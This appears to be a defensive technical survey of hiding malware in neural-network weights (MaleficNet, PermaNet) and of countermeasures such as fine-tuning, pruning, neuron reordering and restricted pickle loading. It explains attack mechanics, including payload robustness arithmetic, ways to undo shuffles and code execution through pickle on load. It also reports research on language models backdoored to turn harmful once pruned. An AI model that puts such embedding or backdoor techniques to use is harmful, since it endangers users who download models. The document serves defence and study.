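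As N increases, the signal grows in proportion to N, while the leftover noise grows only in proportion to the square root of N. A pattern too faint to notice in any one weight can therefore be read reliably from thousands. Fine-tuning adds another term to the total, the sum of each weight's change multiplied by the pattern's value for that weight. Nothing makes those changes follow a secret random pattern, so these products mostly cancel too.

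### The arithmetic for a single bit

For example, a block of 10,000 weights with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.02 might hold one bit at a strength of 0.001, which is within the range that Hitaj and Pagnotta and their colleagues used. The signal is 10,000 × 0.001 = 10. The noise from the original weights has a standard deviation of √10,000 × 0.02 = 2, so the signal is five standard deviations from zero.

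Suppose that fine-tuning changes every weight by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.005, a quarter of the standard deviation of the weights. If these changes are independent of one another, of the weights and of the pattern, the variances add. The noise becomes 100 × √(0.02² + 0.005²) = 2.06, and the signal is still 10, so the ratio drops only to 4.85.

| Treatment | Signal | Standard deviation of noise | Ratio | Chance of misreading the bit |
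|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 2.00 | 5.0 | 1 in 3.5 million |
| Fine-tuning changes of 0.005 | 10 | 2.06 | 4.85 | 1 in 1.6 million |
| Pruning the smaller half | 9.29 | 1.93 | 4.8 | 1 in 1.4 million |

The pruning result is more surprising, since half the weights are now zero. If the weights follow a normal distribution, the larger half accounts for 92.9 per cent of the sum of their squares, so the noise falls only from 2 to 2 × √0.929 = 1.93. The signal falls from 10 to 9.29. Half of the original signal, 5, would remain if pruning were unrelated to the pattern. The other 4.29 arises because pruning is slightly more likely to keep a weight that the pattern pushed away from zero than one that it pushed towards zero.

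That extra contribution depends on the defender ranking the weights by their size after the attacker has marked them, as anyone pruning a downloaded file would. If the defender ranked them by their size in a clean copy instead, the signal would be 5 and the ratio 2.6. Roughly one bit in 200 would then be wrong, which an error-correcting code could still repair.

Hitaj and colleagues put the limit for successful extraction at equal signal and noise. In this example, fine-tuning would reach that limit only if it made random changes with a standard deviation of about 0.098, almost five times the spread of the weights. Changes that large would erase most of what the model had learned, as happened in Gilkarov and Dubin's noise tests.

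The example makes the bit easier to recover than it would be in practice, because it puts only one bit in the block. MaleficNet 2.0 packs 100 bits into every 600 weights. The interference from the other 99 bits then has a standard deviation of γ × √(600 × 99), or about 244γ, against a signal of 600γ. Both grow in proportion to γ, so a stronger pattern cannot raise the ratio above roughly 2.5. About one bit in 140 would be wrong even before anyone modified the model, so the method needs its error-correcting code.

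### The robustness experiments

A model can hold only a much smaller payload when it is spread this widely. Hitaj and colleagues tried to hide the twelve malware samples from their Llama 2 experiment in five image classifiers with 32-bit weights. They counted an attempt as a failure if the model's accuracy fell by more than ten percentage points. The table gives the largest sample that each network could hold, with accuracy on ImageNet in per cent.

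| Network | Parameters | Clean accuracy | Largest sample held | Accuracy with that sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet | 7 million | 62.13 | 0.08 MB | 52.36 |
| ResNet-50 | 23.5 million | 75.69 | 0.10 MB | 74.59 |
| ResNet-101 | 42.5 million | 76.96 | 0.59 MB | 74.51 |
| VGG-11 | 128 million | 70.13 | 1.88 MB | 68.63 |
| VGG-16 | 134 million | 73.37 | 1.88 MB | 71.72 |

Even in VGG-16, the largest sample is about 0.35 per cent of the model's size, whereas half substitution can fill nearly half of a model. An attacker who wants the payload to survive fine-tuning must use either small malware or a very large model.

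To test fine-tuning, the researchers hid the Stuxnet sample in neural networks, retrained each one for a different task and tracked the strength of the signal. They retrained a ResNet-50 that recognised clothes to recognise handwritten digits, for as many epochs as its original training. They also retrained a VGG-11 that sorted small colour photographs into ten categories to sort them into a hundred, and a ResNet trained on ImageNet to tell cats from dogs. In each case the signal weakened at first, while the weights were changing fastest, then levelled off, and the payload remained recoverable.

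In the VGG-11, the signal settled at about 7.5 decibels, or about 2.4 times the standard deviation of the noise. That is close to the ceiling of roughly 2.5 calculated above, so fine-tuning had removed very little of the signal.

The researchers also retrained three other networks on two or three new tasks in a row. In the longest sequence, they retrained an ImageNet ResNet-101 on cats and dogs, then on the hundred-category task, and finally on the ten-category one. Harder tasks weakened the signal more because they changed the weights more, but the researchers could still recover the whole payload at the end. They concluded that destroying it this way would take many varied retrainings.

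They also compared MaleficNet with the older techniques of Liu and colleagues and of both *EvilModel* papers. They used each method to hide Stuxnet in an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50, then fine-tuned the resulting models for 10 to 200 epochs. Even limited fine-tuning disrupted the payloads hidden with the older techniques, while MaleficNet's stayed intact.

In the pruning tests, they removed between 25 and 99 per cent of the weights. They describe MaleficNet as highly resilient, whereas the older methods fail as soon as pruning corrupts a single payload weight. In this comparison, they recorded whether the payload survived but not how well the pruned networks still worked. That matters because a defender would discard a model that pruning had made useless, so a payload surviving in it would be of little concern.

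Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues measured both in five ResNets. MaleficNet's payload survived the removal of half the weights. Removing three quarters destroyed it in three of the networks, but those networks also lost more than a fifth of their original accuracy. The payload was less robust than the single-bit example suggests, since by the same arithmetic pruning 75 per cent of the weights would lower the ratio only from 5 to about 4.3. The difference may come from the pruning method, which applied a single threshold to the whole network, so layers with small weights could lose nearly all of them.

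Hitaj and colleagues ran all their fine-tuning tests with Stuxnet, the smallest of their twelve samples at 0.02 megabytes. In principle, a bit in a larger payload is no easier to erase if the same number of bits share each block. But a larger payload has more places where the error-correcting code can fail, and an attacker who fills a network to its limit has less choice about where to put the payload. The experiments therefore support the claim of robustness most strongly for small payloads in image classifiers.

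There is less evidence on language models. *(A)iSpy* used a related spread-spectrum method and recovered its spread-out data with no bit errors after pruning half the weights. It also found that pruning more than 30 per cent of the weights usually made the models substantially worse at predicting text.

### Removing whole neurons

Unlike magnitude pruning, structured pruning moves the remaining weights to new positions in the file, because it removes entire neurons and makes the layers smaller. MaleficNet's extraction routine then multiplies weights by the wrong entries of each pattern. In the worked example, the signal would fall from 10 to around zero while the noise stayed about the same. The error-correcting code cannot recover the message because almost none of it is left.

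Hitaj and colleagues acknowledge that fine-tuning and pruning a downloaded model defeats both MaleficNet and the older methods. They doubt that many users could do it, since it takes considerable expertise and data similar to the original training set. They add that an attacker can counter this defence by pruning the network before inserting the payload, which leaves few neurons that a defender can remove without badly damaging the model.

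The objection is reasonable if the aim is to make the model much smaller, but a defender who only wants to break the alignment would not need to remove so much. Removing one neuron from a layer shifts everything stored after it in that layer, and most large networks can spare a few neurons. But a determined attacker could try different alignments until the pattern reappeared, and would have fewer to try if only one or two neurons were gone. None of these experiments measured the minimum number of neurons a defender must remove.

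Distillation is a more thorough countermeasure, in which the user trains a new network to imitate the downloaded one and keeps only the new network, whose weights never contained the payload. According to Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues, the original MaleficNet researchers accepted that this would work but considered it unrealistic, because it can take about as much computing as training a model from scratch. It therefore makes little sense for someone who downloaded a model to avoid training one.

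### What cleaning costs the user

Fine-tuning as a defence adds little work only for someone who already planned to fine-tune the model. Everyone else has to find suitable training data, and many publishers do not release theirs. Updating all the weights of a large language model takes several times as much memory as running it, because the software must also store a gradient and usually some running averages for each weight. Freezing most of the model or using LoRA avoids much of that extra memory use but leaves the payload in place.

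Fine-tuning may also remove abilities the user wanted. Training on a narrow set of examples tends to make a network worse at everything else, an effect called catastrophic forgetting. Hitaj and colleagues retrained their networks for completely different tasks, which suited their experiment but would be useless to someone who wanted to keep the original classifier. Lighter fine-tuning on data close to the original does less harm but also changes the weights less.

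Magnitude pruning needs no training data and takes little time, so a model hub could apply it to every upload, but checking the result is difficult. *Demystifying When Pruning Works via Representation Hierarchies* (He, Sun and colleagues) found that pruned language models stayed stable on multiple-choice tests but failed at generating text after moderate pruning. A model answers a four-choice question correctly as long as it still scores the right answer above the other three. When a model generates text, each word depends on the words before it, so early mistakes can carry forward. A user who checked a pruned model only with multiple-choice questions could easily miss the damage.

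Pruning an untrusted model can also trigger a different kind of attack. *Fewer Weights, More Problems* (Egashira and colleagues, 2026) describes language models that seem harmless until the user prunes them. After pruning with any of three common methods, the models followed harmful requests (with a success rate of up to 95.7 per cent), refused innocent ones (up to 98.7 per cent) or inserted content of the attacker's choosing (up to 99.5 per cent). Users need to test the pruned version for safety as well as accuracy, as with the similar attack that quantisation triggers.

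### Payloads that run before the cleaning starts

A user has to load a model before fine-tuning it. MaleficNet 2.0's demonstration puts its extraction routine in the part of a PyTorch file that describes the network's layout, so the routine runs during loading and starts the malware before fine-tuning changes any weights. Pruning also comes too late if the user loads the file in the ordinary way.

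In January 2025, PyTorch's developers changed the default settings to stop files from running code like this, though users can still turn the protection off. Without it, fine-tuning protects the people who later receive the cleaned copy, but not the person who does the cleaning. A company could fine-tune the model on an isolated machine and pass on only the new weights.

Cleaning in place is more useful when the extraction routine arrives separately or waits for some later event. Even then, the original file often stays in a cache or backup folder after fine-tuning. A routine already on the machine could read the payload from that file, so the user has to delete it as well.

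Timing is an even greater problem in federated learning, where many participants train a shared model on their own devices and a central server averages their updates. Hitaj and colleagues simulated 100 participants, one of them malicious, on image, sound and text tasks. Once the shared model had begun to converge, the malicious participant could insert a payload in the first round it was selected for, and averaging its update with the others did not remove the payload. Pruning neurons from the finished model or quantising it before release could come too late, because every participant receives a copy after each round, and an attacker with a program on participants' devices could extract the payload from any of those copies during training.

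## Reordering neurons without changing what the network computes

Removing a single neuron can break a MaleficNet payload because it shifts the weights stored after that neuron. A defender can get the same effect by reordering the neurons in a layer. If a program shuffles them and adjusts the next layer to match, most of the numbers in the saved file move but the network gives the same answers. Two research groups proposed this defence in 2025, and in September 2026 Wood and Stringer extended it to every parameter of a language model.

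Reordering needs no training data and has almost no effect on accuracy. In its complete form, it has stopped every published hiding method researchers have tried it on. However, it moves the payload's bits without erasing them, so an attacker who worked out the original order could still read them.

### Why the order does not matter

Take a network with one hidden layer. The matrix W₁ holds the hidden neurons' weights, one row per neuron, and W₂ holds the weights that the next layer applies to their outputs, one column per neuron. For an input x, the network computes

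output = W₂ f(W₁x),

where f is a fixed function applied to each neuron's sum separately.

A permutation is a reordering, and mathematicians write it as a matrix P that contains a single 1 in each row and column and 0s elsewhere. Multiplying W₁ by P rearranges its rows. Multiplying W₂ by Pᵀ, the reverse permutation, rearranges its columns in the same way. Because f treats every neuron alike, it makes no difference whether the shuffle happens before or after f, and PᵀP cancels out:

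W₂Pᵀ f(PW₁x) = W₂PᵀP f(W₁x) = W₂ f(W₁x).

Any biases move with their neurons. A layer of n neurons has n! possible orders (n × (n − 1) × … × 1), and the network computes the same thing with each of them. For 2,048 neurons, n! has about 5,900 digits.

The table shows a network with two inputs, three hidden neurons called A, B and C, and one output. The function f replaces negative sums with zero.

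| | Order A, B, C | Order C, A, B |
|---|---|---|
| W₁, one neuron after another | (1, −1), (0.5, 2), (−1, 1) | (−1, 1), (1, −1), (0.5, 2) |
| Hidden outputs for the input (2, 1) | 1, 3, 0 | 0, 1, 3 |
| W₂ | 4, 2, 5 | 5, 4, 2 |
| Output | 4 + 6 + 0 = 10 | 0 + 4 + 6 = 10 |

The output is 10 in both cases, and the two versions agree for every other input too. But each of the nine positions in the file now holds a different number than before. If an attacker had hidden one payload bit in each weight, an extraction routine reading the file from start to finish would get the fifth and sixth bits first, then the first four, then the ninth, seventh and eighth.

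### Why error correction does not help

An error-correcting code relies on each bit being in its expected position. After a thorough shuffle, the decoding routine reads an unrelated bit at each position, which matches the right one about half the time. This is the worst possible error rate for the attacker, because a message with half its bits wrong at random is indistinguishable from noise. If every bit were wrong, the routine could recover the message by flipping them all.

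Spreading each bit over many weights does not help the attacker either. In the worked example from the previous section, the signal reached 10 only because each of the 10,000 weights lined up with the matching entry of the secret pattern. Once the weights have moved, their contributions have random signs and typically add up to within about 0.1 of zero.

A partial shuffle is less effective. If half the weights stay in place, the signal is still about 5, which is 2.5 times the noise, and an error-correcting code can fix the few wrong bits. The defence therefore depends on how many weights move and whether they include the ones that carry the payload.

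### Restoring the order after each layer

Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues shuffle the neurons in each layer, or the channels in a convolutional layer. They attach a small function, called a hook, that restores the original order of the layer's outputs before the next layer receives them. The rest of the network needs no adjustment, so the method should work on any layer built from matrix multiplications or convolutions.

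The tests used five ResNets, with 18 to 152 layers, trained to sort small colour photographs into ten categories. MaleficNet was used to hide payloads of 100, 1,024 and 10,240 bytes in the networks. The tests then compared shuffling neurons with pruning and with 1 to 50 epochs of retraining. Shuffling corrupted the payload in every network and at every size, with no loss of accuracy. Retraining corrupted it in only one case, a ResNet-50 after 50 epochs. In ResNet-18, the payload survived pruning of 95 per cent of the weights, which left the network with 22 per cent of its original accuracy.

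The hooks increased running time by 26 per cent for ResNet-18 and by 48 per cent for the largest network, which Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues consider too much for some real-time systems. Shuffling and attaching the hooks added at most 356 milliseconds to loading. Shuffling fewer layers saves time, and moving about 25 per cent of the weights was enough to corrupt the payload in the larger networks, while the smaller ones needed about 75 per cent. The researchers advise shuffling as much as is practical for the user, since an attacker may be able to reconstruct a partly corrupted payload.

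The paper also discusses adjusting the next layer instead of using hooks, which would avoid nearly all of the slowdown, but describes this as less safe because an extraction routine could try several orders. That worry seems misplaced for ordinary layers, because even 64 neurons have about 10^89 possible orders. The hooks may be riskier, since they keep the reverse permutation in memory, where malicious code in the same program could read it.

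### Adjusting the next layer instead

NeuPerm, the method of Gilkarov and Dubin, reorders a layer's neurons and rearranges the next layer's weights to match, as in the derivation above. The result is an ordinary model file that runs at the same speed as the original.

NeuPerm's drawback is that it cannot reorder every neuron. Many networks have residual connections, which add a layer's input to the output of a later layer. The two lists of numbers must be in the same order, so shuffling only one would change the result. NeuPerm leaves those neurons in place and shuffles only the ones inside each block. In the language model Llama-3.2-1B, it shuffles the attention heads (parallel units that let the model draw on earlier words) and the neurons of the feed-forward layers, but not the embeddings.

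Gilkarov and Dubin rebuilt MaleficNet in four image classifiers and the Llama model and measured the hidden signal before and after reordering. The measure is logarithmic, and extraction fails when it is below 1. The ranges cover every sample that fit in each model.

| Model | Parameters moved | Signal before | Signal after |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 | 76% | 4.2 to 5.1 | −10.8 to −8.7 |
| ResNet-50 | 80% | 1.3 to 2.2 | −27.9 to −20.9 |
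| ResNet-101 | 88% | 3.9 to 5.4 | −21.8 to −14.6 |
| VGG-11 | 100% | 5.9 to 8.1 | −56.1 to −19.5 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | about 60% | 6.9 to 7.8 | −2.1 to −0.9 |

NeuPerm passed the test in every case, but by a much smaller margin for the language model. If the figures are in decibels, as in the original MaleficNet experiments, −0.9 means the signal was still about 0.9 times as strong as the noise. An attacker might be able to use a signal that strong by adding more redundancy than MaleficNet does.

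Reordering up to 40 per cent of the parameters in the image classifiers did not stop MaleficNet. This fits the arithmetic above. A signal that starts at 2.4 times the noise, as in the VGG-11 from the fine-tuning experiments, would still be about 1.4 times the noise if 60 per cent of the weights kept their positions.

Reordering barely changed accuracy. Three of the image classifiers scored exactly the same as before, and VGG-11 lost 0.002 percentage points. Llama-3.2-1B went from 18.09 to 18.01 on SQuAD, a reading-comprehension test, well within the variation between runs. But a model that scores only 18 out of 100 is not a very sensitive test of damage, and the later measurements by Wood and Stringer are better evidence that language models tolerate reordering.

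Anyone who wants to use or check NeuPerm faces practical obstacles. Gilkarov and Dubin have applied for a patent and license their code for non-commercial use only, without modifications. They have not published the code for the MaleficNet experiment because it builds on other people's work.

### What the NeuPerm proof covers

Gilkarov and Dubin also calculated an attacker's chance of success. If a program shuffles a layer of n neurons at random, any given neuron keeps its place with probability 1/n. Let d be the largest such probability in any layer and L the number of payload bits in weights that NeuPerm can move. For a payload without error correction, they conclude that

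chance of extraction ≤ d^L.

Even if each bit had a 99 per cent chance of staying in place, a payload of 1,000 bits would survive with a probability of only about 0.00004. If an error-correcting code can repair a fraction δ of the payload's bits, the formula has a second term, exp(−2(1 − δ − d)²L), which also shrinks rapidly as the payload's length L grows.

These formulas assume that every bit moves independently, but bits stored in the same neuron's weights move together. If a whole payload fits in one neuron of a 2,048-neuron layer, it stays in place with probability 1 in 2,048, however long it is. The problem is much worse in attention layers, because NeuPerm moves entire heads and there may be only a few of them.

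The formula for error-correcting codes also counts every moved bit as wrong, but about half will be right by chance, so a code has fewer errors to repair than the formula predicts.

Gilkarov and Dubin acknowledge that NeuPerm has no effect if the payload fits entirely in parameters that the method does not reorder. Llama-3.2-1B has about 600 million such parameters. At one bit each, they could hold roughly 75 megabytes, far more than the size of any malware sample in these experiments.

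The paper describes the result as a limit on an attacker with unlimited computing power, but the derivation assumes that the attacker placed the payload without taking the shuffle into account. It doesn't cover an attacker who designs the payload to be readable in any order.

### Carrying one permutation through a whole language model

Wood and Stringer shuffled the part of a language model that NeuPerm leaves in place. A language model represents each word or part of a word as a list of numbers, 2,048 of them in the small model TinyLlama. Every layer reads this list and adds its result back to it. Because of these additions, every layer must use the same order for the entries, and no layer can change it alone.

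However, all the layers can change it together. *Functional Invariants to Watermark Large Transformers* had already described such a permutation in 2023 as a way to mark a model's ownership, and Wood and Stringer proved that it preserves the model's function. If z is the list and P is the permutation, the method works as follows:

- The program reorders the columns of the embedding matrix, so the model starts with zP instead of z.
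- It reorders the rows of every matrix W that reads the list, giving PᵀW. Since zP × PᵀW = zW, each layer computes the same internal values as before.
- It reorders the columns of every matrix that writes to the list, so each layer adds its result in the new order.
- It reorders the scaling factors in the normalisation steps. These steps also divide the list by its typical size, which doesn't depend on the order.
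- It reorders the rows of the final matrix U, which turns the list into scores for possible next words. Since zP × PᵀU = zU, the scores are unchanged.

This shuffle affects every parameter matrix in a standard model such as Llama. The program also shuffles the neurons inside each feed-forward layer separately, because no other layer depends on their order.

*Functional Invariants to Watermark Large Transformers* (2023) lists further changes, including swapping attention heads and rescaling the normalisation factors. A defender can combine them because each one leaves the output the same.

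### Why a random shuffle is not always enough

An ordinary random permutation may leave some items where they were, so Wood and Stringer use derangements, which are permutations that move every item. Their program draws random permutations and rejects the ones that are not derangements, about 63 per cent of them. This adds very little to the total work.

The difference matters most when there are few items to shuffle. In each layer of TinyLlama, 32 query heads share four key-value heads. NeuPerm moves each key-value head together with its group of query heads, so each layer has only 4! = 24 possible head orders.

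| Heads left in place | Number of orders |
|---|---|
| None (a derangement) | 9 |
| One | 8 |
| Two | 6 |
| All four | 1 |

A given head stays in place in six of the 24 possible orders of four heads, so a payload that fits within that head's weights has a one-in-four chance of surviving. A payload stored as exact bits across all four heads survives only in the one order that moves none of them. MaleficNet's payload survived whenever at least two heads kept their places, which happens in seven of the 24 orders.

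Wood and Stringer tested this by hiding payloads in one TinyLlama matrix at a time and running 100 trials for each combination. The table shows the share of trials in which the payload could no longer be recovered. In the first column, "small" and "large" refer to payloads that overwrite low-order bits.

| Payload and location | NeuPerm | Full reordering with derangements |
|---|---|---|
| MaleficNet, embeddings | 0% | 100% |
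| MaleficNet, feed-forward layer | 100% | 100% |
| MaleficNet, attention | 77% | 100% |
| Small, attention | 77% | 100% |
| Large, attention | 98% | 100% |
| Sign-mapping, attention | 98% | 100% |

NeuPerm scores 0 per cent on embeddings because it does not move them. The attention results are close to what the counting predicts: 71 per cent for MaleficNet, 75 per cent for the small payload and 96 per cent for the large one. The theory also predicts the 100 per cent in the last column, at least for an extraction routine that reads only the original positions.

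Larger models don't necessarily solve the problem, because many have few key-value heads. Llama-3.3-70B has eight, so a small payload confined to one of them would still survive NeuPerm one time in eight.

Four heads have only nine derangements, so derangements alone would not stop a routine that tried every order. The order used in the full method is much harder to guess because the method also shuffles the 2,048 entries of the list.

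### How much the output changes

In exact arithmetic, reordering neurons doesn't change the network's output. But computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions can affect the total. With three significant digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and 100.8 rounds to 101.

Wood and Stringer measured the effect of reordering by running the original and reordered models on 500 sentences from Wikipedia. They calculated the KL divergence, which measures how much one model's output probabilities differ from another's and is zero when they are the same. For comparison, they did the same for quantised versions of the models, including Q8_0 and the coarser Q6_K. The reordering figures are the worst of five random shuffles.

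| Model | KL divergence, reordered | KL divergence, Q8_0 | KL divergence, Q6_K | Same top choice, reordered | Same top choice, Q8_0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyLlama | 0.00058 | 0.0021 | 0.0213 | 98.7% | 97.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.0019 | 0.0010 | 0.1028 | 98.6% | 98.4% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.00087 | 0.0018 | 0.0162 | 98.5% | 97.6% |
| Codestral 22B | 0.00045 | 0.0010 | 0.0086 | 98.7% | 98.3% |

Reordering changed the outputs of three of the four models less than Q8_0 did. In Mistral 7B, it caused almost twice as much divergence as Q8_0, and the largest change in any single word's score was also about twice as great (5.75 against 2.75). However, the reordered model's top choice matched the original's slightly more often than the Q8_0 version's did.

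The researchers confirmed that rounding caused the difference by repeating the TinyLlama test at higher precision. The average KL divergence fell from 0.0005 with 16-bit numbers to 0.00000000006 with 32-bit numbers, and the top choice matched at every position. A user with enough memory for the higher precision can make the difference negligible.

At 16-bit precision, reordering changes the model's most likely next word at roughly one position in 75, so the reordered model may write a different reply to the same prompt. Nothing suggests that the reply would be worse, but Wood and Stringer measured how closely the models agreed and did not test knowledge or reasoning.

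Reordering also affects other files made for the model. A LoRA adapter trained on the original model depends on the original neuron order and will not work properly until the user applies the same permutation to it. The reordered file no longer matches the publisher's signature, so the user must check the signature before reordering.

### A separate tool for each kind of model

A reordering program has to identify which matrices share an order. If it misses one, the model produces nonsense. This mistake is easy to notice, but somebody still has to write and test a tool for each new architecture.

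OpenAI's GPT-OSS models require several separate reorderings. Each of their feed-forward layers contains many alternative networks called experts, and a small router selects a few of them for each word. The router and the attention layers also have biases, and permuting the main list does not reorder some of these biases. Wood and Stringer also had to shuffle the experts and the attention heads, and reorder the neurons inside each expert separately.

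With all of these shuffles, the average KL divergence for the 20-billion-parameter version was 0.0029, higher than for any model in the table. The top choice still matched at 97 per cent of positions.

Wood and Stringer think software could find the permissible permutations automatically by analysing how data flows through a model. Until such software exists, a hub that wanted to reorder every upload would have to skip or refuse unfamiliar models.

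Some architectures have few or no permutable layers, and an attacker can take advantage of this by publishing a model with such an architecture. Gilkarov and Dubin acknowledge this limitation and suggest inserting an extra layer that restores the order, much like the hooks described earlier, although this slows the model somewhat. They also point out that such models are unpopular, which limits how many victims an attacker could reach.

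### When the order itself is the payload

Wood and Stringer's PermaNet attack uses the same symmetry to hide data in the order of neurons. Four neurons can be arranged in 24 orders, enough to represent any four-bit message, and n neurons can store about log₂(n!) bits. TinyLlama's main list can hold 19,580 bits, about 2.4 kilobytes, and its 22 feed-forward layers bring the total to 173 kilobytes. Mistral 7B can hold 714 kilobytes, and GPT-OSS-20B, which has many experts, can hold 2.78 megabytes.

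The extraction routine works out a standard order for the neurons from the weights' values and reads the message from the difference between that order and the actual one, so it doesn't need a copy of the original model.

Shuffling the main list does not necessarily remove a message hidden in the order of a feed-forward layer's neurons. In the small example above, swapping the two inputs would rearrange the weights within A, B and C, but the neurons would still be in the order C, A, B. PermaNet can still identify each neuron, because it recognizes the set of weights in any order. A defender therefore has to shuffle the same dimension the attacker used. Since the defender doesn't know which one that was, it is safest to shuffle all of them.

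This works because a new random order replaces the one that encoded the message. If every order is equally likely, the new order reveals nothing about the old one, just as overwriting low-order bits reveals nothing about what they contained. A derangement leaks slightly more, though less than two bits per shuffle, because an attacker knows that no neuron kept its place.

In a full test, Wood and Stringer filled Mistral 7B to capacity with an animated image and recovered it perfectly. Shuffling the model along every relevant dimension then destroyed the image. The KL divergence from the original model was 0.0019 before shuffling and 0.0016 afterward.

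### Whether an attacker could undo the shuffle

Wood and Stringer say that their method neutralises all known attacks of this kind. They tested it against MaleficNet, overwritten low-order bits, sign-mapping and PermaNet, and argue that the remaining attacks fail because they too need the payload to be in particular places. This is a strong result against published attacks, but only PermaNet's designers had to deal with a defender who reorders the model.

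PermaNet's extraction routine can already calculate a standard order for rearranged neurons. In principle, an attacker could use a similar calculation to put a reordered model back into a known order, then look for an ordinary payload there. Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues raised this possibility in 2025 and suggested sorting as one approach. They did not build or test such an attack, and were unsure whether it would survive retraining or pruning.

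The best evidence comes from research on watermarks, hidden marks that prove who owns a model. The roles are reversed there, because the owner wants to read the hidden data and a thief shuffles the neurons to prevent it.

If the thief has only reordered the neurons, restoring their order is relatively simple because all the original values are still there, according to Akimenkov, Obydenkov and colleagues (2026) in *AWA*. The same should be true of malware, so reordering alone is unlikely to offer lasting protection against an attacker who prepares for it.

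Restoring the order is harder if the weights have also changed. In *Find the Lady*, De Sousa Trias, Mitrea and colleagues (2023) tried ranking neurons by the overall size of their weights. In the layer they examined, the two closest neurons differed in this measure by only about 0.00001, and quantisation disrupted the ranking before it harmed the model's accuracy.

They had much more success comparing each neuron with those in the original model and choosing the closest match. Across nine architectures, this restored the order of the tested layer perfectly after fine-tuning. After 8-bit quantisation, it did so in eight of the nine and placed 98 per cent of the neurons correctly in the other. *Invariant-based Robust Weights Watermark for Large Language Models* (Guo, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) uses the same kind of comparison to undo the shuffling of a language model's embeddings.

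Akimenkov and colleagues found that the matching procedure from *Find the Lady* failed on a ResNet-18 when somebody had modified the weights and then shuffled both the inputs and the outputs of a layer. Their alternative compares how neurons respond to a fixed set of images. On one image collection, it reduced the share of wrong watermark bits after shuffling from 48 per cent, roughly the rate expected from guessing, to zero.

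In *Fostering the Robustness of White-Box Deep Neural Network Watermarks by Neuron Alignment*, Li, Wang and Zhu (2021) used 160 specially designed inputs to identify shuffled neurons in two ResNets so that they could be put back in order. Shuffling reduced the success rates of four watermark checks to zero. In one of the networks, restoring the order raised them to between 95 and 99 per cent, or to between 75 and 90 per cent if the model had also been fine-tuned.

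### Why malware is harder to recover than a watermark

A watermark's owner can keep the original model and check a suspicious copy against it at leisure, but a routine that extracts malware has to work on the victim's machine, often without access to the original. If the routine could download a reference copy, it could usually download the malware instead.

A compact description of each neuron, or a set of test inputs, would take less space than a whole model. Storing either would still make the routine larger and more specific to one model, which removes part of the advantage of hiding the payload in the weights.

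A few misplaced neurons may not destroy a watermark that averages over many weights, but they could ruin a hidden program unless the attacker had added enough error correction.

Attackers could avoid the need to restore the order by using features that don't depend on it. Several watermarks and model fingerprints already work this way:

- *Towards the Resistance of Neural Network Watermarking to Fine-tuning* (2025) reports that a watermark based on the frequency patterns of an image classifier's filters was detected in every test after shuffling.
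- *SELF* (2025) identified a language model with 1.3 billion parameters after a permutation carried through all its layers.
- *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) found that fingerprints of this kind stayed stable in two larger language models, while a direct comparison of the weights became much less reliable.

However, a fingerprint only has to show that two models are related, and a watermark is usually short. One order-independent method that Akimenkov and colleagues tested averages all of a layer's filters and stores 128 bits. The smallest malware sample in the MaleficNet experiments, at 0.02 megabytes, is more than a thousand times larger. Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues expect that simple ways of making a payload independent of order, such as repeating it in every part that might move, would greatly reduce how much a model could hold.

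Defenders can also make the original order harder to recover by quantising the model or overwriting its low-order bits as well as reordering it. This would disrupt methods of recovering it that depend on exact values. The combination would also protect against more of the published attacks, since reordering stops spread-out payloads that may survive rounding. None of the three papers on reordering tested the combination.

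Besides moving the weights, a defender can change their values in ways that cancel out. *SELF* did this to attention layers in the same language model. The weights changed considerably while the attention scores stayed the same, so a routine that sorted neurons by their original values would no longer find them. The *SELF* fingerprint still identified the model, so some information survives the change, but nobody has yet shown that an attacker could use it to carry a working program.

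## Keeping the weights and discarding everything else in the file

Quantising, pruning and reordering change only the weights, so they don't remove a payload stored elsewhere in the file. They also can't stop the code that some model files run as they load, before any tool can change the weights. A defender can solve both problems by reading only the weights from a downloaded file, writing them to a new file and discarding the rest. The weights keep their exact values, so the model loses no accuracy, but any payload hidden in those values also survives.

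### Why loading a model can run code

A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding a Python object, and a small interpreter inside Python carries them out one by one. The interpreter keeps intermediate results on a stack and takes the most recent one first. One instruction fetches a named function from a Python library. Another, REDUCE, takes a function and its arguments from the stack and calls the function. When the interpreter reaches STOP, it returns the finished object. *A Large-Scale Exploit Instrumentation Study of AI/ML Supply Chain Attacks* (Casey, Santos and Mirakhorli, 2024) explains how attackers exploit this interpreter.

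Legitimate model files need these instructions too. A PyTorch file uses them to call a function that assembles each tensor (a block of numbers, such as one layer's weights) from raw bytes. An attacker can instead name a function that runs operating-system commands. The command then runs during loading, before the user has used the model. Even fetching a function can trigger code, because Python runs a library's start-up code when it imports the library.

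Security researchers have warned about pickle since 2011. Even so, *Zero-Trust Artificial Intelligence Model Security Based on Moving Target Defense* (Gilkarov and Dubin, 2025) cites an estimate that about 55 per cent of the models on Hugging Face use pickle-based formats, and a JFrog finding that 95 per cent of attacks of this kind target pickle.

Casey and colleagues compare eight ways of saving a model and mark only safetensors as safe, but the methods they mark unsafe carry quite different risks. Pickle and its extensions, such as Joblib and Dill, can run code on loading. Keras models in the HDF5 format can contain a Lambda layer, which wraps an arbitrary function, though Keras versions after 2.13 require the program that loads the model to define that function. In the attack on ONNX, a format for moving models between frameworks, the payload sits in a descriptive field and runs only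 if the victim uses a script that reads and executes it. By that standard, safetensors would also be unsafe, because it has a field for descriptive text.

### Limiting what a pickle file may call

A restricted loader checks each function that a pickle file requests against a list of approved ones. The list has to name individual functions, because approving a whole library allows everything in it. Gilkarov and Dubin describe a restricted loader from Uber that approved whole libraries, so attackers could still reach Python's built-in functions for executing any text as code.

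PyTorch's restricted loader, weights-only mode, permits the functions that rebuild tensors, along with simple containers such as lists and dictionaries. It rejects anything else unless the user approves it by name. It has been the default since version 2.6, released in January 2025.

In April 2025, PyTorch's developers disclosed CVE-2025-32434, a flaw that allowed a crafted file to run code even in weights-only mode. It affected versions up to 2.5.1. Version 2.6 had already fixed it, so upgrading protects against it. The flaw mattered most to careful users of older versions, who had turned the mode on and were relying on it to open untrusted files.

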